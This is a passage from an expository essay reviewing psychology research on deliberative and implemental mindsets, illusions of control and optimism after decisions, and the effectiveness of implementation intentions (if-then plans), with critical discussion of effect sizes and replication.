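If making a decision closes the mind, people who have decided should also notice less irrelevant information. In 2007 Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen gave people concentration tests that contained both relevant and irrelevant information. According to Achtziger and Gollwitzer, people in a deliberative mindset were better at recognising the irrelevant information afterwards. Rahn adds that people in an implemental mindset were better at remembering information that served the goal. Greater effort or alertness in one group would not alone explain these results, because each group was better at remembering a different kind of information.

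In 2014, Büttner and colleagues looked for the same difference in vision, using a version of the Müller-Lyer illusion. This illusion makes a line seem shorter when the wings at its ends point inwards and longer when they point outwards. They drew lines with both sorts of wings at each end, forming an X, and asked people to compare them with plain lines of the same length. Someone who attends only to the middle of the figure sees mainly the inward wings and should judge the line too short, while someone who takes in the whole figure should judge it longer. Gollwitzer and Keller report that people in an implemental mindset were more likely to judge it too short.

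The illusion is an indirect measure, because researchers infer where people looked from how long they thought a line was. Büttner and colleagues therefore also tracked people's eyes as they viewed pictures of scenes. People in an implemental mindset concentrated on the objects in the foreground, while people in a deliberative mindset spread their gaze more evenly over the scene. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came from a quirk in how people judge lines.

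People can attend to a narrower range of information and still examine it thoroughly. Rahn used the standard exercises before a series of 40 lotteries and recorded how long people took to decide, how often they looked at each type of information, and what they chose. People in an implemental mindset went through a more intense decision process than people in a deliberative one, but both groups made the same choices. A defender of mindset theory can reply that people had good reason to study the lotteries closely because they were the task at hand. If so, closed-mindedness applies only to information that looks irrelevant, and researchers have to specify beforehand which information that is.

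It also matters whether people who have decided shut out unwelcome information or only useless information. For the bookkeeper, an article praising accountancy is useless, but a warning that the college may close is very useful, though unwelcome. Beckmann and Gollwitzer (1987) studied this in *Deliberative versus implemental states of mind*, with men who were choosing a woman to talk to. In Rahn's account, men who had chosen remembered more about the chosen partner than undecided men did, and less about the rejected one. We would also expect this if they were justifying their choice to themselves.

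Rahn, like Achtziger and Gollwitzer, also mentions that people in that research who had decided gave priority to information relevant to what they were about to do, even when it did not favour their decision. This is harder to explain as self-justification. Rahn notes that they were especially good at remembering possible obstacles. If this is right, the bookkeeper should still take in the warning about the college, because it affects her plans.

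### Whether the decision makes the difference

The standard exercises differ in much more than whether a person has decided. The planner has spent 20 minutes practising planning and thinking about particular days and places, while the deliberating person has thought about broader matters such as whether she would be happier. Rahn points out that psychologists have found similar differences between concrete and abstract thinking even when no decision is involved. Planners also complete a list of steps, which could put them in a better mood.

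Differences in topic or mood look like less likely explanations than concreteness or practice. People write about much the same topics whether they describe problems or projects. In the fairy-tale experiment, 42% of topics concerned careers, 31% lifestyle and 27% relationships, with almost no difference between the two groups. Mood is a serious worry for research on optimism, but Rahn reports that neither Fujita and colleagues nor Büttner and colleagues found mood effects, so it is a poor explanation for their results on attention. The standard exercises cannot rule out concreteness or practice.

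The choice method removes most of the differences in topic, concreteness and practice, and it still produced effects on thoughts, memory for nouns and memory for other people's plans. Puca and Schmalt also used it in 2001 and found that people thought more realistically about value and chances before they chose a goal than afterwards. The method's remaining weakness is that someone interrupted before a choice has an unfinished task, which may affect her thinking whether or not she is weighing the options.

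Rahn devised a method that matches the two groups even more closely. Everyone rates the same eight arguments about making cyclists wear helmets. One group then names the strongest argument on each side, while the other says whether they favour such a law and gives the best argument for their own view. The task takes about five minutes and involves no planning. In Rahn's experiment with this method, those who had taken a side won more money in a ring-toss game. But this result concerns performance rather than attention, and those who took a side had only stated an opinion, without forming an intention to do anything.

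Other researchers have produced mindset effects in participants who made no decision themselves. In *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, Brandstätter, Giesinger, Job and colleagues (2015) had people read the thoughts of a student who was either considering a semester abroad or planning one, or listen to them in a recording of about three minutes. Rahn judges the results consistent with mindset theory, although the participants had only imagined themselves in the student's position.

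Together with the case of the women who started planning after an assignment, this suggests that preparing to act, or even following someone else's preparations, can produce an implemental way of thinking. Deciding would then matter mainly because it usually gets people to start planning. A direct test would have some people decide without planning and others plan without deciding. People can be asked to plan without deciding, as Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Ratajczak did with undecided students, but they did not measure how the students processed information.

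Researchers also disagree about what counts as a normal state of mind. Some leave out a control group, arguing that people facing something new are already in a deliberative mindset. The noun experiment contradicts this, because its controls resembled the women who had chosen. In the fairy-tale experiment, the controls fell between the two mindset groups. Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether a difference between the mindsets comes from deliberation opening people's minds, planning closing them, or both.

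The early experiments are also small by current standards. The groups in the noun experiment had 16 women each, and Gollwitzer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. Rahn connects mindset research with the wider doubts about psychology that followed the Reproducibility Project. Researchers in that project repeated 100 studies published in 2008 and obtained similar levels of statistical significance in only 36% of cases. That figure can't show whether any particular mindset experiment would replicate, but it is a good reason not to rely on the exact size of the effects. The broad contrast in what people think about is better supported, because several teams have found it with different methods.

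Rahn advises experimenters to finish within 20 minutes of creating a mindset, because the effects fade. The bookkeeper's training takes three years, so the mindset from the evening she decided cannot keep her at college, though planning her week may put her back in an implemental mindset every Sunday.

### Acting and evaluating

Mindset theory also covers the two later phases, but almost nobody has tested it there. Achtziger and Gollwitzer wrote in 2018 that research had yet to examine either mindset. Their description of the *actional mindset* draws on Csikszentmihalyi's work on "flow", or complete absorption in what one is doing. A nurse putting in a drip should attend to whatever guides her hands, not to whether she chose the right career or is any good at it. She should also judge the relevant information without the planner's optimism, which would not help her place the needle.

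In the *evaluative mindset*, people should judge their results accurately and impartially. Rahn thinks researchers may have neglected this mindset partly because it sounds much like the deliberative one. She also suggests that researchers prefer the earlier phases because these offer a chance to help people before they act.

The actional mindset may be hard to study with the usual carry-over experiments, which create a state of mind and then measure it with a different task. If the theory is right about how absorbed people are while acting, giving them a memory test would end the state the experimenter wanted to measure.

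## Optimism, illusory control and persistence after a decision

Mindset theory also predicts that deciding changes how people judge their chances. People try harder when they think success depends on them, so those who are planning should overestimate their control over events, while those who are still deliberating should judge it more accurately.

### A light that nobody controls

Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989), in *Effects of deliberative and implemental mind-sets on the illusion of control*, tested this prediction with a task that Alloy and Abramson had developed for research on depression. A person sits in front of a box with a light and a button. On each trial she either presses the button or leaves it alone, and then sees whether the light comes on. At the end she states, as a percentage, how much control she had over the light. Her actual control is the difference that pressing makes:

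control = chance of light after pressing − chance of light after not pressing

If the light came on after 75% of presses and 25% of trials without a press, a participant would have 50 points of control. Gollwitzer and Kinney set both figures at 75% for some participants and at 25% for others, so pressing made no difference and the correct answer for control was always zero.

Gollwitzer's *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control* describes the first experiment, in which each participant used two boxes to try to turn on a light over five blocks of 20 trials. The deliberating participants had to find out which box they were more successful with, and could switch after each block. The planning participants fixed the order of the boxes before they began, then tried to turn on the light as often as possible. When the light came on in 25% of trials, both groups judged their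 control accurately. When it came on in 75%, the deliberating group was still accurate, but the planning group believed they had control.

The illusion appeared only with the frequent light because people tend to mistake frequent success for control. Suppose someone presses the button in 20 of 40 trials. At 75%, the light follows 15 of her presses, which seems to show control unless she notices that it also comes on in 15 of the 20 trials when she does nothing. At 25%, it follows only five presses, so she has little success to take credit for. If planning simply led people to give higher ratings, the planners would have overrated their control over the infrequent light too.

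The two groups in this experiment had different tasks, a flaw that worried its designers. People comparing two boxes need an accurate idea of their control, while people trying to produce as much light as possible may benefit from an exaggerated one. In a second experiment, participants therefore did the standard weighing or planning exercise and then all worked with one box under the same neutral instructions. A control group went straight to the box. Those who had planned claimed the most control over the light, those who had weighed claimed the least, and the control group fell in between.

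The second experiment is better evidence for a mindset, since writing about moving house has nothing to do with a light. However, it used only the light that came on often, so the evidence that planners judge accurately when success is rare comes from the first experiment, which has the weaker design.

### Beliefs about oneself and one's future

People's beliefs about a box with a light may be easy to change because the box is unfamiliar, but their beliefs about their own intelligence or chances of divorce are based on years of experience. In *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) tested whether the two exercises would affect these beliefs too.

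In 1988, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people have mildly flattering beliefs about themselves, their control over events and their future. This left Taylor with the problem of explaining how such people ever make use of bad news. She and Gollwitzer later suggested that people might suspend their illusions while deliberating and assess their prospects realistically.

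In their first study, 81 students did one of the exercises and then rated their mood, self-esteem and general optimism. They also rated how likely they were to have a car accident, get divorced, become depressed, develop a drinking problem or be mugged, and how likely these things were for an average student of their sex. Taylor and Gollwitzer subtracted each student's total for herself from her total for the average student. A student who gave herself 2 for every misfortune and the average student 3 would score 15 − 10 = 5, meaning she thought she was at less risk than the average student.

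Across the studies, deliberators were in a worse mood than planners, thought they were more at risk and viewed themselves less favourably. Control participants typically scored in between. Gollwitzer later added that even the deliberators thought they were safer than the average student, so deliberation weakened this illusion without removing it. He also reports analyses in which mood did not explain the effect on perceived risk.

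The exercises are a more serious problem than mood. Deliberators had to list the difficulties they expected if they went ahead, while planners listed steps that they were told should guarantee success. A student who has just written down what could go wrong if she leaves her boyfriend may be more pessimistic about divorce, whether or not she has decided to leave him. One could test this by asking planners to list difficulties as well.

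The control group is also hard to interpret. It consisted of 22 psychology students, 18 of them women, who answered the questions together in a classroom in about ten minutes. The other students took part individually, and the exercise alone took them 30 to 40 minutes. Taylor and Gollwitzer admit that testing the controls in a group may have been "a false economy".

### Whether planning adds optimism or deliberation removes it

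The control group matters because deliberation may be the unusual state, as the noun experiment suggested for memory. Taylor and Gollwitzer cite at least 120 investigations in which most people thought misfortune was less likely to happen to them than to their peers. If people are usually that optimistic, commitment could restore optimism just by ending the deliberation that had lowered it.

In *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior*, Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) repeated the risk study with a better control group. They randomly assigned 114 high school students to the weighing exercise, the planning exercise or a search for the letter "m" in a Czech text, all in the same setting. The students then rated four misfortunes over which people have some control, such as obesity, and four over which they have little, such as a partner's early death.

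For the controllable misfortunes, planners scored 7.69, controls 6.21 and deliberators 5.60, where higher scores mean that people thought themselves safer than average. The deliberators did not differ reliably from the controls. The planners were more optimistic than the controls, though the difference was statistically reliable only after adjusting for negative feelings. The groups did not differ on the uncontrollable misfortunes. Planning therefore seems to have increased optimism here only about misfortunes that people could control.

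In their other experiment, 75 students pumped up 20 balloons on a screen. Each pump added five cents to a balloon's value, but the balloon could burst anywhere between 2 and 116 pumps, and then the student lost its money. Students could stop at any time and bank what they had. On the balloons they saved, planners pumped an average of 46.25 times, controls 45.64 and deliberators 37.76. This time the deliberators pumped less than the controls, while the planners pumped about as much.

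In an unpublished thesis that Gollwitzer describes, Wulf (1991) gave the light task to patients with severe depression, who usually judge their lack of control realistically. Patients who had done the weighing exercise gave the same low ratings as the control group, but those who had done the planning exercise claimed a great deal of control.

| Experiment | Measure | Deliberators compared with controls | Planners compared with controls |
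|---|---|---|---|
| Gollwitzer and Kinney | Control over the light | Lower | Higher, but not reliably |
| Wulf | Control over the light, depressed patients | Same | Much higher |
| Keller and Gollwitzer | Safety from controllable misfortunes | Same | Higher, on weaker evidence |
| Keller and Gollwitzer | Pumps per saved balloon | Lower | Same |

Planners were more optimistic or bolder than deliberators in every row, but the controls resembled planners in some studies and deliberators in others. Keller and Gollwitzer suggest that the balloon task encouraged everyone to take risks, because it was exciting and people usually earn more if they pump more. A similar explanation fits Wulf's patients, since deliberation can hardly remove an illusion they did not have. Both explanations came after the results, but they make sense together if a mindset's effect depends on how optimistic people would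 have been without it.

The claim that commitment produces optimism is therefore too simple. These experiments support a difference between weighing a decision and planning how to carry it out, but in some of them the planners' state of mind looked much like that of the controls, perhaps because the controls were not in a neutral state. Most people are pursuing several goals on any given day, so a control group includes many people who have already made decisions.

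### Whether deliberators are more realistic

The balloon task also casts doubt on the idea that deliberators see the world more accurately. The best strategy was to aim for about 59 pumps, the average point at which the balloons burst. On the balloons they saved, all three groups stopped too early. The deliberators stopped earliest, and their caution likely cost them money.

Rating oneself as safer than average is also a poor measure of any one person's realism. A student who never drinks is right to think she is unlikely to develop a drinking problem. A group can be too optimistic on average, but an experimenter who doesn't know what will happen to the participants can't tell which of them are wrong.

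Gagné and Lydon avoided this problem in 2001 by asking people to predict whether their romantic relationships would last. According to Gollwitzer, deliberators made more accurate forecasts than planners, especially about the long term, without being pessimistic. In the same year, Puca found that deliberators overestimated their chances of success on a task less than planners did. The deliberators also referred more to their past performance, which may explain the difference. The bookkeeper might do the same by looking up her old school marks before she decides.

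Planners and deliberators also differ in how they predict time, though under narrower conditions. In *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, 151 people estimated how long they would need to complete personal goals, and planners gave shorter estimates than deliberators. In a second study of 78 people, the effect appeared among those with little motivation to return a report.

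The findings on risk-taking are less consistent. Keller and Gollwitzer cite a 2014 study by Hügelschäfer and Achtziger of hypothetical gambles, in which women took more risks after planning than after deliberating, while men took fewer. Rahn's lotteries produced no difference in choices. The balloon result may depend on the students not having been told the odds, because optimism can affect people's judgement less when they know the exact odds.

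### Trying longer and giving up sooner

Illusions would help people pursue their goals only if they changed people's behaviour. Gollwitzer describes three 2002 studies of persistence by Brandstätter and Frank. In two of them, planners spent longer than deliberators on an unsolvable puzzle and on a self-paced computer task. The exercises had this effect only when either desirability or feasibility was high and the other was low, for example when a task was attractive but success looked unlikely.

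This restriction makes sense because a closed mind is useful mainly when there is something to reconsider. People have little reason to stop an attractive, easy task or to continue a dull, hopeless one. Pösl had found a similar pattern in an unpublished 1994 thesis, in which planners started to act sooner than deliberators only if they had to choose between two courses of action.

In the third study, planners gave up much sooner than deliberators when a task looked impossible or when persisting brought no benefit. Gollwitzer concludes that their persistence is flexible, not stubborn. This is surprising, because people who overestimate their control should be slow to notice that they have none. The light experiments may explain this. Planners misjudged their control when the light came on often and the evidence looked encouraging, but they judged it accurately when the light rarely came on.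 If the same holds for longer projects, the bookkeeper would keep studying after one failed exam among several passes, but would leave quickly if she learned that the college had lost its licence.

This explanation makes the theory harder to test, since persisting longer and giving up sooner now both count in its favour. To test the explanation, researchers would have to specify beforehand how bad a task's prospects must look before planners should abandon it.

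Armor and Taylor (2003) tested whether optimism improves performance. Their participants went on a scavenger hunt across a university campus, and planners did better than deliberators. Planners were also more confident in their abilities, expected to do better and thought the hunt would be easier, and these beliefs statistically accounted for their advantage. Gollwitzer notes that earlier research had only assumed this optimism was useful, because no study had measured both beliefs and performance.

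The result supports the theory, but it does not establish that confidence caused the success, because Armor and Taylor assigned people to an exercise, not to a level of confidence. A scavenger hunt rewards planning, so practice in working out when, where and how to do things might have both improved people's performance and led them to expect to do better. If the planners were right to expect a better result, some of their optimism was accurate rather than illusory.

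All these tasks took place soon after the exercises, so they are weak evidence about persistence over months or years.

### How robust the effects are

The repeat of the risk study gives some idea of how fragile these findings are. Keller and Gollwitzer chose their sample size assuming that the exercises would separate planners from deliberators by about 0.7 standard deviations. For controllable misfortunes, the gap works out at about 0.5, and nearly half of it came from a single item, the risk of committing a felony. Small samples often miss smaller effects, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

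Some of the results also depended on how Keller and Gollwitzer analysed the data. Across all eight misfortunes, the three groups did not differ reliably (p = .134, meaning that differences at least this large would arise about 13% of the time if the exercises had no effect). Adjusting for negative feelings lowered p to .042, just below the usual limit of .05. But they measured those feelings *after* the questions about misfortune, so the students' answers could have affected how they felt. The difference between planners and deliberators on controllable misfortunes is more secure because it was significant with and without the adjustment.

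Another reason for caution is that the effects seem to depend on many conditions: whether people can control the outcome, whether they feel a conflict, how motivated they are and, in one study, whether they are men or women. Bayer and Gollwitzer (2005), in *Mindset effects on information search in self-evaluation*, tested whether people's opinion of themselves also matters. Each condition is plausible, and the need for conflict appeared in two separate lines of research. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will find some differences by chance, and they can always blame a failed experiment on a missing condition.

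In 1999, Weinstein and Lyon reported a conflicting result from a study of people considering whether to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas. Those who had decided to test saw themselves as more at risk than those who were undecided. Keller and Gollwitzer reply that deciding to test is not the same as doing a planning exercise, and that the study should have asked about unrelated risks. They are right, and a simpler explanation is that people who think they are in danger are more likely to decide to test. But Keller and Gollwitzer's reply also weakens the link with the Rubicon, because it implies that a real decision isn't enough to put someone in an implemental mindset.

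### Choosing without planning

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, come closer to isolating the choice itself. They reexamined a claim by Langer (1975), who reported that people were more reluctant to part with a lottery ticket they had chosen than with one they had been given. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing makes people feel more likely to win. The 2021 paper reports 17 preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) and 10,825 participants in total.

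In most of the experiments, people chose or were given lottery numbers that were equally likely to win, or chocolates that looked identical. Choosing made no difference to how likely people thought they were to win, how much they bet or how much they expected to enjoy the chocolate. In the first experiment, choosers rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale and non-choosers at 5.45. The measures were sensitive enough to detect an effect. When some numbers really were more likely to win, people who could choose bet 25 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for those who couldn't.

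Choosers seemed more optimistic in four experiments that asked for exact probabilities. With three boxes, one of which contained a prize, they gave their own box a 35.6% chance on average, compared with 32.1% among people who had received a box at random. Klusowski et al. suspected a selection effect. Suppose a few people believe from the start that the middle box is lucky. If they can choose, they all take it, but if the experimenter hands out boxes at random, only a third of them get it. The choosers will then be more confident on average, even though choosing hasn't made anyone more confident.

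The last two experiments tested this by also asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. In one, 33% of these people already thought the boxes had unequal chances. The average estimate for the box people considered most likely to win was 39.9% before the choice and 38.4% after it. The other experiment produced the same pattern, so the choice reflected people's beliefs and did not inflate them.

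These results count against the strongest version of the mindset claim, that deciding is enough to make people optimistic. They have much less bearing on what Gollwitzer and Kinney found. Klusowski et al. did not ask anyone to weigh a serious problem or plan a project, and they measured beliefs about the chosen option instead of an unrelated task. Picking one of three identical boxes takes a moment and leaves nothing to plan, so a defender of mindset theory can fairly say that these people were never in a deliberative mindset. A closer test would ask people to judge an unrelated gamble just before or just after making a choice that required serious thought.

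Selection is also an unlikely explanation for the main mindset experiments. The experimenters assigned the exercises at random, and a student who thinks highly of her plan to learn the piano has no reason to expect more control over a light. Selection is harder to rule out outside the laboratory. If the bookkeeper is more confident about nursing than her undecided colleague, her decision may have raised her confidence, or she may have chosen nursing because she was already confident.

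## How if-then plans work and how much they help

Even if the bookkeeper is confident, she still has to open her textbooks, and many people with firm intentions never act on them. *Implementation Intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) describes a review in which Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses, each an average of many studies. Intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in what people later did. Gollwitzer's figure for attaining a goal implies only 9%, perhaps because it is easier to do something, such as study every evening, than to achieve a goal by doing it, such as passing anatomy.

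Correlations like these can overstate the influence of intentions. Someone who has run every Sunday for years intends to run next Sunday and will do so, but largely out of habit. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* avoids this problem by pooling 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ, and psychologists write a difference between groups in these units as *d*.) So intentions do affect behaviour, but a fairly large change in intentions produces a smaller change in behaviour, a shortfall psychologists call the *intention-behaviour gap*.

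### A goal and a plan for reaching it

The bookkeeper's goal intention might be "I intend to pass the anatomy exam." A matching implementation intention would be "If I have cleared the supper table on a weekday, then I will sit down at my desk and open my anatomy notes." Unlike the goal, which specifies a result, the plan specifies a situation and what she will do in it. "If I have time, I will study" would be a poor plan, because she would still have to decide every evening whether she had time.

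*Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (Gollwitzer and Brandstätter, 1997) lists several reasons why people with a goal fail to start. They may miss an opportunity or be unable to choose how to act. The situation may also prompt an old habit, as when the bookkeeper clears the table and turns on the television.

The plan is supposed to help in three steps:

1. By choosing a situation as her cue, she makes it easier to call to mind, and so she is more likely to notice it.
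2. By linking the cue to a response, she stores an association between them in memory.
3. When she meets the cue, the association starts the response quickly, with little mental effort and without a fresh decision.

Habits work in much the same way, but they take many repetitions to form. Gollwitzer claims that a single deliberate act can have the same effect, which he describes as delegating control to the environment. Keller and colleagues describe a switch from effortful control by the goal to automatic control by the situation.

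An if-then plan is narrower than the implemental mindset, although people form both by thinking about when, where and how to act. *Implementation Intentions and Efficient Action Initiation* (Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer, 2001) warns against confusing the two. The mindset carries over to unrelated tasks, whereas a plan prepares one response to one situation.

### Noticing the cue and storing the link

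Gollwitzer and Oettingen's *Planning Promotes Goal Striving* reviews the experiments on the first two steps. Webb and Sheeran found in 2004 that people with a plan missed fewer of the cues they had specified and did not mistake similar things for those cues. Achtziger, Bayer and Gollwitzer had people listen to two messages at once and repeat one aloud. Words describing the planned situation disrupted the repeating much more in people with a plan than in people with only a goal.

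This attention can make people worse at other things. Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen asked people to listen to a story and pick out every five-letter word. Those who had planned to press one key for "Laura" and another for "mouse" did better with these two words but worse with the other five-letter words. Wieber and Sassenberg found that cues from a plan slowed people down even in an unrelated task. If the bookkeeper's cue were the sound of the dishwasher finishing, she might find it harder to follow a telephone call when the machine stopped.

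To test the link between the cue and the planned response, Webb and Sheeran presented the cue without people consciously seeing it. It still made the response easier to bring to mind. In their analyses, how readily the cue came to mind and how strongly it was linked to the response together explained why planners were more likely to reach their goals. This supports the theory more strongly than showing only that plans work, which almost any theory of planning would predict.

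If-then plans don't seem to work by making people more committed to the goal or more confident of reaching it. Webb and Sheeran checked this in 2008 with 66 studies that had measured commitment or confidence after people made their plans, and found that planning had a negligible effect on both.

### Starting without deciding again

Gollwitzer and Brandstätter tested the speed of the response with 60 male students, whose goal was to argue convincingly against a man making xenophobic remarks on videotape. All the students marked the best moments to interrupt him. A third also told themselves "I will speak up here!" at each mark. When the students later answered the man, those with a plan spoke up on average 4.8 seconds away from the moments they had marked, compared with 6.0 seconds for the others.

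The plans improved the arguments only of students who were interested in the subject. Raters scored the arguments from 1 to 4 for how convincing they were. Among interested students, planners scored 2.8 and the others 2.3. Among students with little interest, planners did worse, at 2.4 compared with 2.7. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter conclude that a plan helps only people who have something useful to do when the cue arrives.

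If the response is automatic, it should also work when people are distracted. Brandstätter and colleagues first tested this with 41 patients at a German hospital for opiate withdrawal. All of them agreed at ten in the morning to write a curriculum vitae by five that afternoon. Half then planned when, where and how they would start writing it, and the other half made the same kind of plan for eating lunch.

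Among patients who still had withdrawal symptoms, 8 of the 10 who had planned the writing handed in a curriculum vitae, and none of the 11 who had planned lunch did. Among patients whose symptoms had passed, 4 of the 10 who had planned the writing handed one in, and none of the 10 who had planned lunch did. The groups had rated their commitment to the task almost equally, a little over 4 on a nine-point scale.

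The difference is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the planners had also told the experimenter in writing when they would start. They may have felt that this was a promise, whereas the others had promised only to finish by five. Brandstätter and colleagues acknowledge that the patients in withdrawal also had more free time than patients not in withdrawal, which could explain why they benefited at least as much from a plan.

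The other three experiments were less open to this objection because they measured reactions in thousandths of a second. People pressed a key when a number appeared on a screen and did nothing when a letter appeared. They prepared for one particular number either by resolving to respond to it especially fast or by writing it down many times. Brandstätter and colleagues then measured how much faster people responded to that number than to the others:

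| Participants | Advantage after resolving | Advantage after copying |
|---|---|---|
| 20 patients with schizophrenia | 49 ms | 24 ms |
| 20 students and university employees | 36 ms | 25 ms |
| 68 students memorising or associating to syllables | 34 ms | 5 ms |
| 33 students tracking a moving circle | 83 ms | 62 ms |

The students in the last two rows were doing two tasks at once, and Brandstätter and colleagues varied how hard the main one was. The advantage was about the same in the easy and hard versions. For the students tracking the circle, for example, it was 90 milliseconds when tracking was easy and 80 when it was hard. But these students responded somewhat more slowly to the prepared number when tracking was hard, so the planned response seems to need some attention, though not much.

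The wording used in these experiments is also a problem. The students with two tasks told themselves "I definitely want to respond to number 5 as quickly as possible" (or number 3, for those tracking the circle). Brandstätter and colleagues count this as an if-then plan because it links a situation to an action. But Wieber and Sassenberg gave their comparison group an almost identical sentence as an example of a *goal* without a plan. The results may therefore show the benefit of any firm resolution about one number. The patients with schizophrenia used a real if-then sentence, so their result is easier to interpret.

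A fast, low-effort response could still come from a quick conscious decision. Bayer and colleagues tried to rule that out in 2009 by presenting the planned cue subliminally. The cue sped up the responses of people who had a plan but not of those who had only a goal. Schweiger Gallo and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people with a phobia of spiders, some of whom had planned to ignore any spider they saw. The planners' visual cortex responded less to pictures of spiders within about 120 milliseconds, whereas a conscious effort to act takes at least 300. Both results concern very simple responses. A cue might get the bookkeeper to her desk without further thought, but she would still have to think to fill in an application form.

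### The Christmas Eve reports

In the best-known demonstration outside the laboratory, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter asked 86 students in Munich, a week before Christmas, to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and post it to them. The students were to finish the report within two days after Christmas Eve. Half of them also chose a time and place for writing, such as after breakfast in a quiet corner of the living room. They pictured the scene and silently committed themselves to the plan.

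According to Gollwitzer and Brandstätter, 71% of the planners wrote the report on time, compared with 32% of the others. Ten of the 12 planners who wrote on time did so on the day they had chosen. Gollwitzer and Oettingen later described the planners as about three times as likely to write the report, but 71% is only a little over twice 32%.

The percentages also cover only 36 of the 86 students, the 17 planners and 19 others who returned a report with a usable code. If the groups began with 43 students each, 12 planners (28%) and 6 others (14%) are known to have written on time. The ratio is still about two to one, but a difference of that size in a sample this small could be due to chance.

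Students who planned wrote their reports sooner, on average 2.3 days after Christmas Eve compared with 7.7 days for the others. Planning did not increase the number of reports that arrived, and the planners' reports were shorter, averaging 183 words compared with 258. These results fit the theory rather well, since a plan is meant to start an action at a chosen moment, not to make people care more about it. They are weaker evidence that plans help people reach goals they would otherwise abandon.

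In a companion study, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter asked female students about their own projects for the Christmas break. The students completed 62% of difficult projects when they had already decided when and where to start, and 22% when they had not. For easy projects, the figures were 84% and 78%. However, the researchers had not assigned these plans, and students were more likely to have made them for projects they considered important and nearly finished. The effect remained after adjusting for these differences, but differences the researchers did not measure could still have contributed to it. The researchers had expected plans to help slightly less with difficult projects, but only difficult projects reliably benefited.

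### How large the effect is

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants in total. People who added an if-then plan to a goal did better than people with only the goal (*d* = 0.65).

Suppose that students on the bookkeeper's course study for an average of 10 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 4 hours. A *d* of 0.65 would mean that those with a plan studied for 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 hours more on average. If the hours follow a bell curve, the average student with a plan would study more than about 74% of those without one, compared with 50% if plans had no effect.

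Later estimates are lower. In 2024, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests and found effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. According to *Implementation Intentions*, a glossary entry on the website The Behavioral Scientist, the effect on behaviour change was 0.27 and the average over all outcomes was 0.36.

The same entry gives two corrections for publication bias, which arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. One estimates which weak results are missing and adds them, which left the average almost unchanged at 0.35. The other averages over several models of how studies come to be published, which reduced the effect to 0.15 (plausible range 0.08 to 0.22). The overall average and both corrections come from the website's account of the paper, so they deserve less weight than the range from 0.27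 to 0.66.

| Estimate | *d* | Extra study per week in the example | Students without a plan whom the average planner exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 tests, goal attainment | 0.65 | 2 h 36 min | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 1 h 26 min | 64% |
| 642 tests, behaviour only | 0.27 | 1 h 5 min | 61% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes, stronger correction | 0.15 | 36 min | 56% |

The 2024 analysis included outcomes such as thoughts and feelings, which are not goals in the ordinary sense, so its average is not fully comparable with the earlier 0.65. But the figure for behaviour, which is what most people want a plan for, is also well below 0.65. Small early studies with striking results, such as the one with the opiate patients, probably made plans look more effective than they are, so the lower figures do not mean that plans have become less effective. The effect stays above zero even after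 the strongest correction, and a plan takes about a minute to make.

In the 2024 analysis, plans had larger effects when they had an explicit if-then form and when people rehearsed them. This supports the idea of a stored link, because a vaguer or unrehearsed plan should leave a weaker association. The kind of cue seems to matter less. *Psychology of Planning*, a 2025 review by Sheeran and Gollwitzer, reports that times, places, thoughts and the moment between two tasks can all serve as cues.

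### Results outside the laboratory

Field trials give a better idea of how well plans work when an organisation tries them on the public. The Behavioral Scientist describes one by Nickerson and Rogers, who studied 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked some of them what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing before that. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among people who received no call.

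That is a *d* of about 0.02. Much of the shortfall arose because most people never spoke to a caller, and so were never asked to make a plan. Among those who did, the estimated effect was 4.1 percentage points, or a *d* of about 0.08. It was 9.1 points in households with one eligible voter, but there was no reliable effect in households with several, possibly because people who live with other voters already arrange when to go. The comparison was with people who received no call, so it is also unclear how much an ordinary reminder would have helped.

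Sheeran and Orbell (2000) found a much larger difference among 114 women at a rural medical practice in England. Of those who wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening, 92% attended within three months, compared with 69% of the others. The women were already highly motivated, and only half of those who received the study's questionnaire had returned it. The result is therefore a good guide to how much planning helps people who want to be screened, but it can't be reliably extended to everyone on the practice's list.

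Voting and screening each need only one well-timed action, but going to the gym requires people to start again several times a week. Carrera and colleagues (2018) found that planning did not increase gym attendance. This is hard for the theory to explain, since a stored link should work as well on the tenth occasion as on the first. Other studies of repeated behaviour found benefits. Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite one in which plans helped students do their mathematics homework at a set time every week for four weeks, and another in which plans increased exercise. It may matter how unpleasant the action is and how often something else gets in the way, but these are explanations after the fact.

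A recent meta-analysis of 42 studies, published between 1975 and 2025 and covering 12,957 children, found that plans also helped children reach their goals, with a small-to-medium effect.

### What plans need from commitment

Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer also found that plans worked better when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. This suggests that planning can make commitment more effective but cannot replace it. Linking supper to her anatomy notes does not give the bookkeeper a reason to want to be a nurse. If she stopped caring about nursing, she could notice the cleared table, think of her notes and still turn on the television.

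The commitment need not be strong, however. The opiate patients rated theirs below the middle of the scale, and the Munich students were unpaid volunteers with no obvious reason to care about a report on Christmas Eve. Plans still changed what both groups did. People may need only enough commitment for the cue to take effect, though more may help further.

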